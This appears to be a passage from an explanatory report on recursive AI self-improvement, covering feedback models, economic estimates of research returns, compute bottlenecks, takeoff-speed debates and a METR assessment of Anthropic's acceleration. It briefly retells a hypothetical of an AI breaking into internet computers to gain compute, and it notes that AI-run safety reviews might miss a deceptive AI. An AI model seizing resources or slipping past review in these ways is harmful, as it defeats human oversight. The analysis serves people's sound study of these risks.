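As an invented example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in a company's AI could speed up research by 3 percent, but overworked reviewers and a shortage of chips let only half of that benefit through, leaving a gain of 1.5 percent. If the remaining problems become 2 percent harder, R is 0.75. If the company then reorganises its reviews so that 80 percent of the benefit gets through, the gain rises to 2.4 percent and R to 1.2. The company has crossed the critical point without making its AI more intelligent,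 which is why Burtsev says the threshold does not lie at a particular level of ability.

His R determines what happens to a small lead, and does not count new improvements in the way that k counts neutrons. Suppose one of two identical companies has a lucky idea in January. If R is below 1, the other company gradually catches up, because the leader has moved on to harder problems. If R is above 1, the gap widens, because the leader's better AI more than makes up for the harder problems.

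In the simplest version of the model, extra money or researchers speed up progress without changing R, so a rapid rise in benchmark scores does not prove that AI research has become supercritical. In a nuclear pile, by contrast, adding uranium raises k. In practice, extra resources may raise R too, since more chips could let a company test more of its AI's ideas. Burtsev accepts that compute can raise R in this way.

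### Crossing without noticing

A company could also pass the critical point without any visible change. Suppose the next system takes six months to arrive and, with no help from AI, a lead would shrink at a rate of 100 percent a year. By Burtsev's formula, if R is 1.05, a lead takes about 21 years to double, which is too slow for anyone to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of research. If R is 2, it takes about 16 months.

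The pile behaved similarly. Fermi found that with one control rod a centimetre from its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to change by a factor of 2.7. A physicist who watched for five minutes could hardly have told whether the pile was above or below the critical point.

The delay also limits how fast a lead can grow. When R is 2 and a new system takes six months, a lead cannot double in less than six months, however many researchers or chips a company adds. The lead can grow faster only if R rises or the delay shrinks.

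Burtsev expects supercritical periods to end. If a research approach has a limit, progress becomes harder near it, and R eventually falls below 1. A new approach could then raise the limit and start another supercritical period. AI might therefore cross the critical point several times, in both directions.

### Critical only together

Two pieces of uranium can each be too small to sustain a chain reaction but become supercritical when pushed together, because neutrons that escape from one can split atoms in the other. Burtsev finds that AI companies could behave the same way. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another.

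Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to an average of 0.6 further improvements at that company and 0.5 at the other. Each company alone is well below the critical point, but together they produce 1.1 improvements for every one they started with, then 1.21 in the next round, and the number keeps growing. If each company measured only its own feedback, both could truthfully report that they were below the critical point even though the industry as a whole was above it.

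Openness can therefore matter more than effort in this model. Burtsev compares three closely connected groups that each work at 80 percent of normal effort with three rival blocs that work at 120 percent but share less. The rivals reach artificial general intelligence after 9.0 years, and the connected groups reach it after 9.8. The connected groups then take another 2.8 years to reach superintelligence, while the rivals take about 4.5.

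### What the scenarios assume

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate how the model works, and says they are not forecasts. He set the starting pace so that, without feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts. He placed AGI halfway to the limit of the current approach and superintelligence four fifths of the way. His main scenarios differ only in the strength of the feedback, a, and his formula gives the highest value of R in each.

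| Scenario | Highest R | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The weakly supercritical scenario is a reason not to treat R = 1 as a point of no return. R rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before general intelligence arrives. The advance from general intelligence to superintelligence happens below the critical point, yet takes 12 years instead of 72 because earlier gains have already made research much faster. Over so few rounds, the strength of the feedback matters more than whether R is just above or just below 1.

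The two fastest scenarios depend on an even bolder assumption, that AI research is already well past the critical point when they begin in 2026. By the same formula, R is then 1.5 in one and 3.75 in the other. The scenarios show what would follow if the assumption were true, but they are not evidence for it. Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has directly estimated the strength of the feedback, the share of it that reaches new systems, or how quickly the remaining problems become harder.

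## When self-improvement would sustain itself

Burtsev had to assume how strong the feedback in AI research is. Economists have tried to estimate it, using theories they first developed to explain progress in whole economies.

Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Suppose an AI takes two months to find an improvement that makes its successor twice as fast at research. If the next improvement is equally hard to find, the successor needs only one month. If it is twice as hard, the successor needs two months, and progress continues at the same pace. If it is three times as hard, the successor needs three months, and progress slows down. In all three cases each machine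 designs a better one, as Good assumed, but only the first case leads to an explosion.

Ideas have become harder to find in most fields that economists have studied. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Whether self-improvement would sustain itself depends on whether AI would add research labour faster than the problems became harder.

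### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the usual model of this race in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed staff would improve A by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage falls as A rises.

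With a fixed staff, growth therefore always fades. Jones's explanation for the steady growth of real economies was that the population had kept growing, which supplied more researchers. AI offers another source of them. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers the company's chips can run, which is compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A.

Putting this into the first formula gives

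yearly gain in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Efficiency now appears with the exponent r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent includes λ because more efficient AI means more researchers, and −β because their work has become harder. If r is 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. If r is above 1, that percentage keeps rising even though the company adds no chips or people, so the acceleration sustains itself. If r is below 1, the percentage falls.

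If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, for example, r is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.9, and each doubling takes about 7 percent more time. The table compares these two cases with a company that relies on a fixed human staff, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers, β = 0.4 | AI researchers, β = 0.6 | Fixed human staff, β = 0.6 |
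|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Fifth | 9 months | 16 months | 5 years |
| Tenth | 6 months | 22 months | 42 years |

The two companies with AI researchers are hard to tell apart after one doubling, but by the tenth, one is moving more than three times as fast as the other. The last column shows that feedback can save a lot of time even when it is too weak to sustain an acceleration. When β is 0.6, progress with AI researchers slows down, but the company still reaches its tenth doubling in about 14 years, while the company with human staff needs more than a century.

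### Estimating the returns

Many economists work with the ratio λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research effort, because r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, the critical value is 1. Below 1, progress would gradually slow even if investment in AI-driven research continued, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

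Researchers can estimate this ratio without knowing λ or β separately. In the Jones model, A grows at a steady percentage rate only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same percentage rate as each other. Suppose progress in a field has been steady, and efficiency doubled five times while the research workforce doubled four times. The returns are then 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, the same as in the accelerating example above, compared with 0.83 in the fading example.

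Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4 by comparing how quickly software efficiency had doubled in several fields with the growth in research effort. A study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of its three intervals, only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1.

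Ho and Whitfill themselves warn against relying on such numbers. They used counts of published papers to represent research effort, but ideas move between fields. Language models, for instance, depend on residual connections, a design feature that came largely from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate. All the estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast, so, as Chan and colleagues note, some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. That would make the returns look too high.

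A deeper problem is that Jones designed his model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, but an automated company might multiply its research labour many times over within a few years. The model doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

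### More researchers or better ones

In this version of the model, AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it a kind of lower bound, since a company could also use its AI researchers to make AI smarter. Chan and colleagues agree that making AI smarter could matter a great deal, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius.

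Tadepalli makes the same point with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the Jones model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as doubtful that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

An experiment by METR supports this doubt. It had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR interviewed people who had worked on the same problem and estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but they had largely stopped finding new ones once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues, who report this result, compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take everything within reach and then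 need a ladder. The agents' results come from a single run, and better models may find more improvements.

### Adding up the loops

The Jones model combines everything AI contributes into one number. Cunningham and colleagues separate that contribution into feedback loops, each made of links that researchers could measure. The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 percent.

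The most important loop has two links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. The loop's strength is the product of the two links' elasticities. If 1 percent better algorithms raise capability by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 1 percent, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.

Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones, whoever does the searching. They provide tools and ideas to build on, but the easiest improvements have already been made. If this direct loop has a strength of 0.6, the two loops add up to 1.1, and the acceleration sustains itself because the total exceeds 1. The accelerating example above used the same numbers, with 1 − β at 0.6 and λ at 0.5, so the total is Ord's exponent r.

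Because the links in a loop multiply, one very weak link makes the whole loop weak. But the loops add up, so several modest ones can exceed the threshold together. In one loop, a company with better AI earns more money, buys more chips and uses them to train still better AI. This loop doesn't count towards self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, which allows no growth in compute. The AI industry could therefore fall short of that standard and still speed up for as long as customers and investors paid for more chips.

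The links can also change. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI research makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further progress on the cheaper step can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the work it is good at until the remaining work limits progress. They think AI will help most where it can easily check results, such as in making models less expensive to run, and less in designing new kinds of network.

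An acceleration could also stay narrow, because the self-improvement loop requires only the skills used in AI research. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, and so at improving its own ability to optimise them, while improving much more slowly at most other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method, such as one for learning continually from experience, that quickly made AI better at everything else.

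### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI research is to the threshold, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In past models, each extra ECI point was associated with roughly 15 percent more training compute, and they assume that a 15 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency would also add one point. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year, so a 15 percent gain in efficiency took about 15 percent more research inputs. A model that is one point better therefore makes up for the extra difficulty of the next point only if it makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

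One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. To estimate how much a point raises productivity, the researchers looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

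The researchers think even the fourfold figure is too high. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and research does not speed up as much as engineering does, because it also needs experiments. But 9 percent is an average, and the benefit per point has been rising. If the first eight points had added only 1 percent each, the last eight would have had to add almost 18 percent each to reach the same total. In that case, a fourfold gain would mean the newest models were already past the threshold.

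The threshold is just as uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold for recent frontier models. The same formula requires about 18 percent per point at the lower rate but only about 7 percent at the higher one, in which case the estimated 9 percent would be enough. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration but could soon begin to do so. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also write that AI is likely approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the same analysis, so their statement is not independent support.

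### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli replaces the single measure of AI progress with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. He concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration, which he calls a "software-driven intelligence explosion", requires both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

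Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the work in a research project and finishes its share almost instantly. People still have to do the remaining 10 percent. If every task is necessary, the project can go at most ten times as fast as it would without AI. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest part of a process comes to determine the pace of the whole.

Now suppose that AI can do almost every task but never needs less computing power to run. The company's chips can support only a fixed number of AI researchers, so as it automates more tasks, it has fewer of them for each one. As ideas become harder to find, this fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress, as a human staff of fixed size would.

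Tadepalli turns both requirements into ratios that have to exceed 1. For the first ratio, he divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency, meaning the work it does with the same compute, by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07 when both rates are measured in doublings per year.

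No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute, which his scenario holds fixed. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. From 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, he calculates how much research work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. After adjusting for how well some tasks can substitute for others, he gets a capability ratio of 3.45.

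| | Best estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | n/a | n/a | 49% |

To see how much the uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible values. In 49 percent of them, both ratios exceeded 1. He warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose and on his model being right, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

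His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency had the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Efficiency is also what researchers know least about. Tadepalli's figure combines four estimates that differ more than tenfold. The highest is based on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science exam has fallen, and by itself it would put the ratio at 1.36. The lowest, from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, would put it at about 0.1. They retrained older kinds of network with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs, leaving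 a factor of only 2.6 that was independent of scale.

If most algorithmic progress works only because developers keep adding compute, a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute looks very unlikely. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger training runs because they expected to have ever larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for methods that made better use of the chips they had. Both explanations fit the history, because compute grew throughout it.

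The capability estimate has weaknesses too. Tadepalli's figure for the spread of long tasks depends on only 15 of METR's timed tasks, the ones that took people longer than four hours. When he includes all tasks longer than an hour, he gets a much lower figure, which would reduce the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. A task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. For example, choosing what to study next might take a person ten minutes and still be one of the last tasks that AI does well.

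### Whether experiments hold research back

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. A company could have a million excellent AI researchers who spent most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. With more labour, researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, or they might soon have nothing left to do until their ideas were tested at full scale.

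Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to changing prices. If compute becomes cheaper compared with staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, research effort can keep growing with labour alone, and the condition for an explosion is the same as in the Jones model. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if new ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

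The data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Measuring research compute directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, far above 1. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

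A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support opposite conclusions. Over several years, the price of compute falls by 90% and wages double, so compute becomes 20 times cheaper relative to staff. The company responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee. Compute now takes up a larger share of its budget despite the lower price, which suggests that compute easily replaces people.

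But the company's largest models now need 1,000 times as much compute as before. An experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages, yet the company has cut the number of experiments per employee only tenfold and accepted a much larger bill. This suggests that people cannot easily replace experiments. Better algorithms do not help, because they reduce the cost of experiments and of the largest models equally.

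Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. They have better data for compute than for experiments, but taking the size of the largest models into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The result for experiments also has a serious weakness. The researchers had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company had always spent a third as much on research as on training its models. This makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. The OpenAI figure is also in doubt. Josh You of Epoch AI, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other development runs in 2024 as on final training runs.

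Self-improvement might not sustain itself even if labour could partly replace compute. Ho and Whitfill consider this case and estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. Extra AI researchers then add to only the remaining third, so every estimate of the returns to research must be divided by three. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of their other central estimates stays above 1 either.

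Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will work in the largest models from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some of these predictions from very small models, and AI might learn to make better ones. Better predictions would weaken the bottleneck without new chips, but only while they kept improving.

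Companies could easily learn more about this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from extra staff alone but a great deal from doubling both, a company that automated its researchers would soon be limited by its supply of chips.

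## How fast progress could go past the threshold

A company whose progress has become self-sustaining may still improve slowly. In the accelerating example above, the first doubling of efficiency took a year and the tenth took six months. People who agree that AI will cross the threshold therefore disagree about whether the most dramatic stage would last hours, months or years.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting speed

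Yudkowsky gave some of the shortest estimates. In 2008 he used "fast takeoff" to mean one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could take almost any length of time from seconds to years.

His main reason is that an AI would choose the quickest ways to improve. Building a chip factory takes years, while rewriting software might take an hour. He compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 percent in an hour. An AI that could reinvest the 0.1 percent gain every hour would end the year with about 6,300 times what it started with. The AI would turn to slower methods only when the quick ones ran out.

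He also thinks people underestimate how much a computer can do in a short time. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so a human brain can perform only about a hundred steps one after another in each second. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 100 trillion sequential steps in a day. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, they would have made only about one trillion remarks.

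*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how an AI might speed up without any new ideas. A hypothetical AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also benefits from the extra computers.

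Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would either fade out or explode, and that anything in between was unlikely. One reader objected that no one can rule out a six-month takeoff without making a numerical prediction. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales cover only a small part of the range of possible speeds, so he could expect AI to fall outside that part without knowing its exact speed.

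That reply isn't convincing, because the speed of AI research is still tied to human timescales. As a reader of the post pointed out, people would do the early work and would go on making the AI's parts for some time. The internet example also fits today's AI badly, because when a company already runs its models on a large share of the world's best chips, there is no reserve of computing power 10,000 times larger for them to take over.

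Yudkowsky's 2013 paper suggests a way to tell what limits a field, which is to check whether its equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' thinking time is the scarce resource. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their work. AI companies run their chips day and night, so by this test AI research looks more like astronomy, and faster researchers would spend much of their time waiting. Yudkowsky accepts that slow equipment could delay an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slow the reaction in a nuclear pile.

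### An estimate of months to years

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reached more moderate figures by simulating what would happen after AI took over all AI research. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. In their simulations, AI speeds up research by a limited amount at first, further improvements become harder to find, and software eventually approaches a limit.

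Davidson's estimate of the limit is the most doubtful part. He asked people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become, and called the answers especially speculative. After readers commented, he agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make a very dramatic intelligence explosion more likely than in the simulations.

### Equations that run to infinity

Many models of self-improvement use the formula from the previous section in a shorter form:

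yearly gain in A = k × A^r.

Here A is the AI's ability or efficiency and k is a constant. In the accelerating example, where r was 1.1, each doubling took about 93.3 percent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take

1 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 years,

and A becomes infinite at the end of them. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects this to happen literally. They expect the curve to fit for a while, perhaps through a huge rise in ability, and then to fail before the fatal date.

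Ord shows that whether A becomes infinite depends partly on the formula chosen. If A's rate of increase is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential (a constant percentage each year) makes A infinite at a finite date. But if A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher adds to that number at a rate proportional to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another, the percentage growth rate keeps rising forever while A stays finite on every date.

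Such cases are rare among smooth equations, in which every improvement instantly helps to produce the next. Real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI, a step can last months or years if it requires a new model. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time.

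Suppose A starts at 1, each turn takes six months, and each turn adds A² to A. If A grew continuously at this rate, it would reach infinity after six months. Growing in steps, A is only 2 after six months, then reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. It never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of turns fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

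### Ord's theorem

Infinite ability at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many turns before that date. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains in ability from each. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

The first requirement is that turns shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps. The second requirement, that the total of the gains has no ceiling, is much easier to meet. The gains can stay the same size, or even shrink, as long as they do not shrink too fast. Even enormous gains cannot make up for turns that shorten too slowly.

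In the first of two examples from Ord, turn number n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits. A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the total time for the turns, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit.

In the second process, turn number n takes 1/n^1.01 years, slightly less than in the first, and adds 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but it gains only about 10 in the first ten years and about 500 in the first hundred. The first process, which has no singularity, would be far more dangerous to anyone living through it, so the theorem is a poor guide to what people should fear.

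The theorem helps prevent the mistake of treating shrinking doubling times as a sign that ability will become infinite. Suppose a company takes a year to build each new model, and, comparing each model with the one before it, the first is twice as capable, the second four times and the third sixteen times. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three. But each generation still takes a year, and if that doesn't change, ability remains finite.

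Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the number of steps an AI can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. If the error rate falls steadily from 1 percent to zero over ten months, the number of steps rises from 69 to about 139 after five months and 693 after nine. It becomes infinite at ten months, but only because the AI has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord similarly argues that METR's time horizon could become infinite while an AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

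### Solomonoff's doublings

Ord's clearest example of a shrinking generation time comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2022 and 2076.

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

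2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Length without a floor | Length with a floor | Completed with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | year 2 |
| Second | 4 times | 1 year | 1 year | year 3 |
| Fourth | 16 times | 3 months | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
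| Fifth | 32 times | 6 weeks | 3 months | year 4 |
| Tenth | 1,024 times | 34 hours | 3 months | 5 years 3 months |
| Twentieth | 1 million times | 2 minutes | 3 months | 7 years 9 months |

Without a floor on the time per generation, engineers would have to design and manufacture the twentieth generation of computers in two minutes. With a floor, computers are 32 times as fast as the original by year 4, and their speed then grows 16-fold each year, reaching 512 times the original by year 5 and about 8,000 times by year 6. Speed stays finite, but each 16-fold increase would have taken eight years at the original pace.

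The version without a floor also helps explain why estimates of takeoff speed differ so much. The explosion takes four years counting from the first doubling, but two days counting from when a doubling takes one day. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly puts a fast takeoff at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

Real computers would not follow even the early rows this closely, because chip improvements become harder to find. Ord considers a more gradual sequence plausible, in which progress starts at a steady percentage rate set by human researchers. It speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, then settles at a much higher steady rate once that time can't fall any further. It levels off as AI approaches a limit, which might come from silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. An explosion could therefore end well below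 the highest intelligence that physics allows.

### What sets the floor

Generation times depend on the kind of improvement. Ord estimates decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for a better method for the first stage of a model's training, and seconds for a change to the software around a finished model. The quickest loops would probably run out of improvements soon, because an AI that keeps rewriting the software around itself still has the same model underneath. The floor therefore depends mostly on the slower kinds of improvement.

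**Training runs.** *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats the months needed to train a model from scratch as a possible bottleneck, but concludes that workarounds may exist. One is more efficient training. If AI found a method that needed an eighth of the compute, a four-month run would take about two weeks on the same chips. But the company would have to use the saving to finish sooner, and companies have usually preferred to train a more capable model.

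AI could write the code for an experiment almost instantly and stop hopeless experiments early, but it would still have to wait for the results of any large ones it needed. Eth and Davidson see possible ways around the cost of experiments, though the estimates in the previous section don't settle whether these would work.

**Chip production.** AI could considerably shorten chip design, but it would have more trouble speeding up factory construction and manufacturing, since a new factory takes years to build and a finished design spends months in production. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect feedback through chip technology and chip production to start more gradually than feedback through software, but eventually to become potentially very fast. They estimate that the theoretical maximum is about 100 times the recent pace, with effective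 compute doubling roughly every day instead of every three months. They acknowledge that technical problems or human bottlenecks could keep progress well below that.

People decide how long human review takes, so it is the easiest limit on speed to remove. Suppose a new model takes 26 weeks, with 12 for training, 8 for experiments, 4 for safety review and 2 for writing code. An AI that writes code instantly saves only two weeks. If AI also cuts training and experiments to a quarter of their length, the total falls to 9 weeks, almost half of it review. A company in a close race would then have a strong reason to shorten the review or let AI do it. But the reviewers are there partly to catch a faulty or deceptive AI, so giving their work to a similar AI could defeat that purpose.

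### When a finite speed is still too fast

Ord does not think a floor would make self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the world would go through a decade of progress every year, although the curve would have the same shape as before and would not be explosive in the mathematical sense.

Institutions would still struggle, because their procedures take a fixed amount of time. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor, a law that took two years to pass would pass only after a 256-fold increase, equal to sixteen years of progress at the original pace. If each doubling also brought a new AI model, a safety team that needed six months to study one would finish as its second successor appeared. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which might reveal this problem as it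 develops.

How much time people have to respond also depends on when they can see the progress. When Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a two-year takeoff would be enough for his argument, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. A project would be harder to hide now that leading models need huge data centres, but a company can still keep its best model for internal use. If it doubled that model's ability every three months and released a new version once a year, its staff would see each of the four doublings, while the public would see a single 16-fold jump.

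## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers at METR examine internal records of this hidden kind of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably now the main reason.

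METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models.

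### A steeper line

METR's main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

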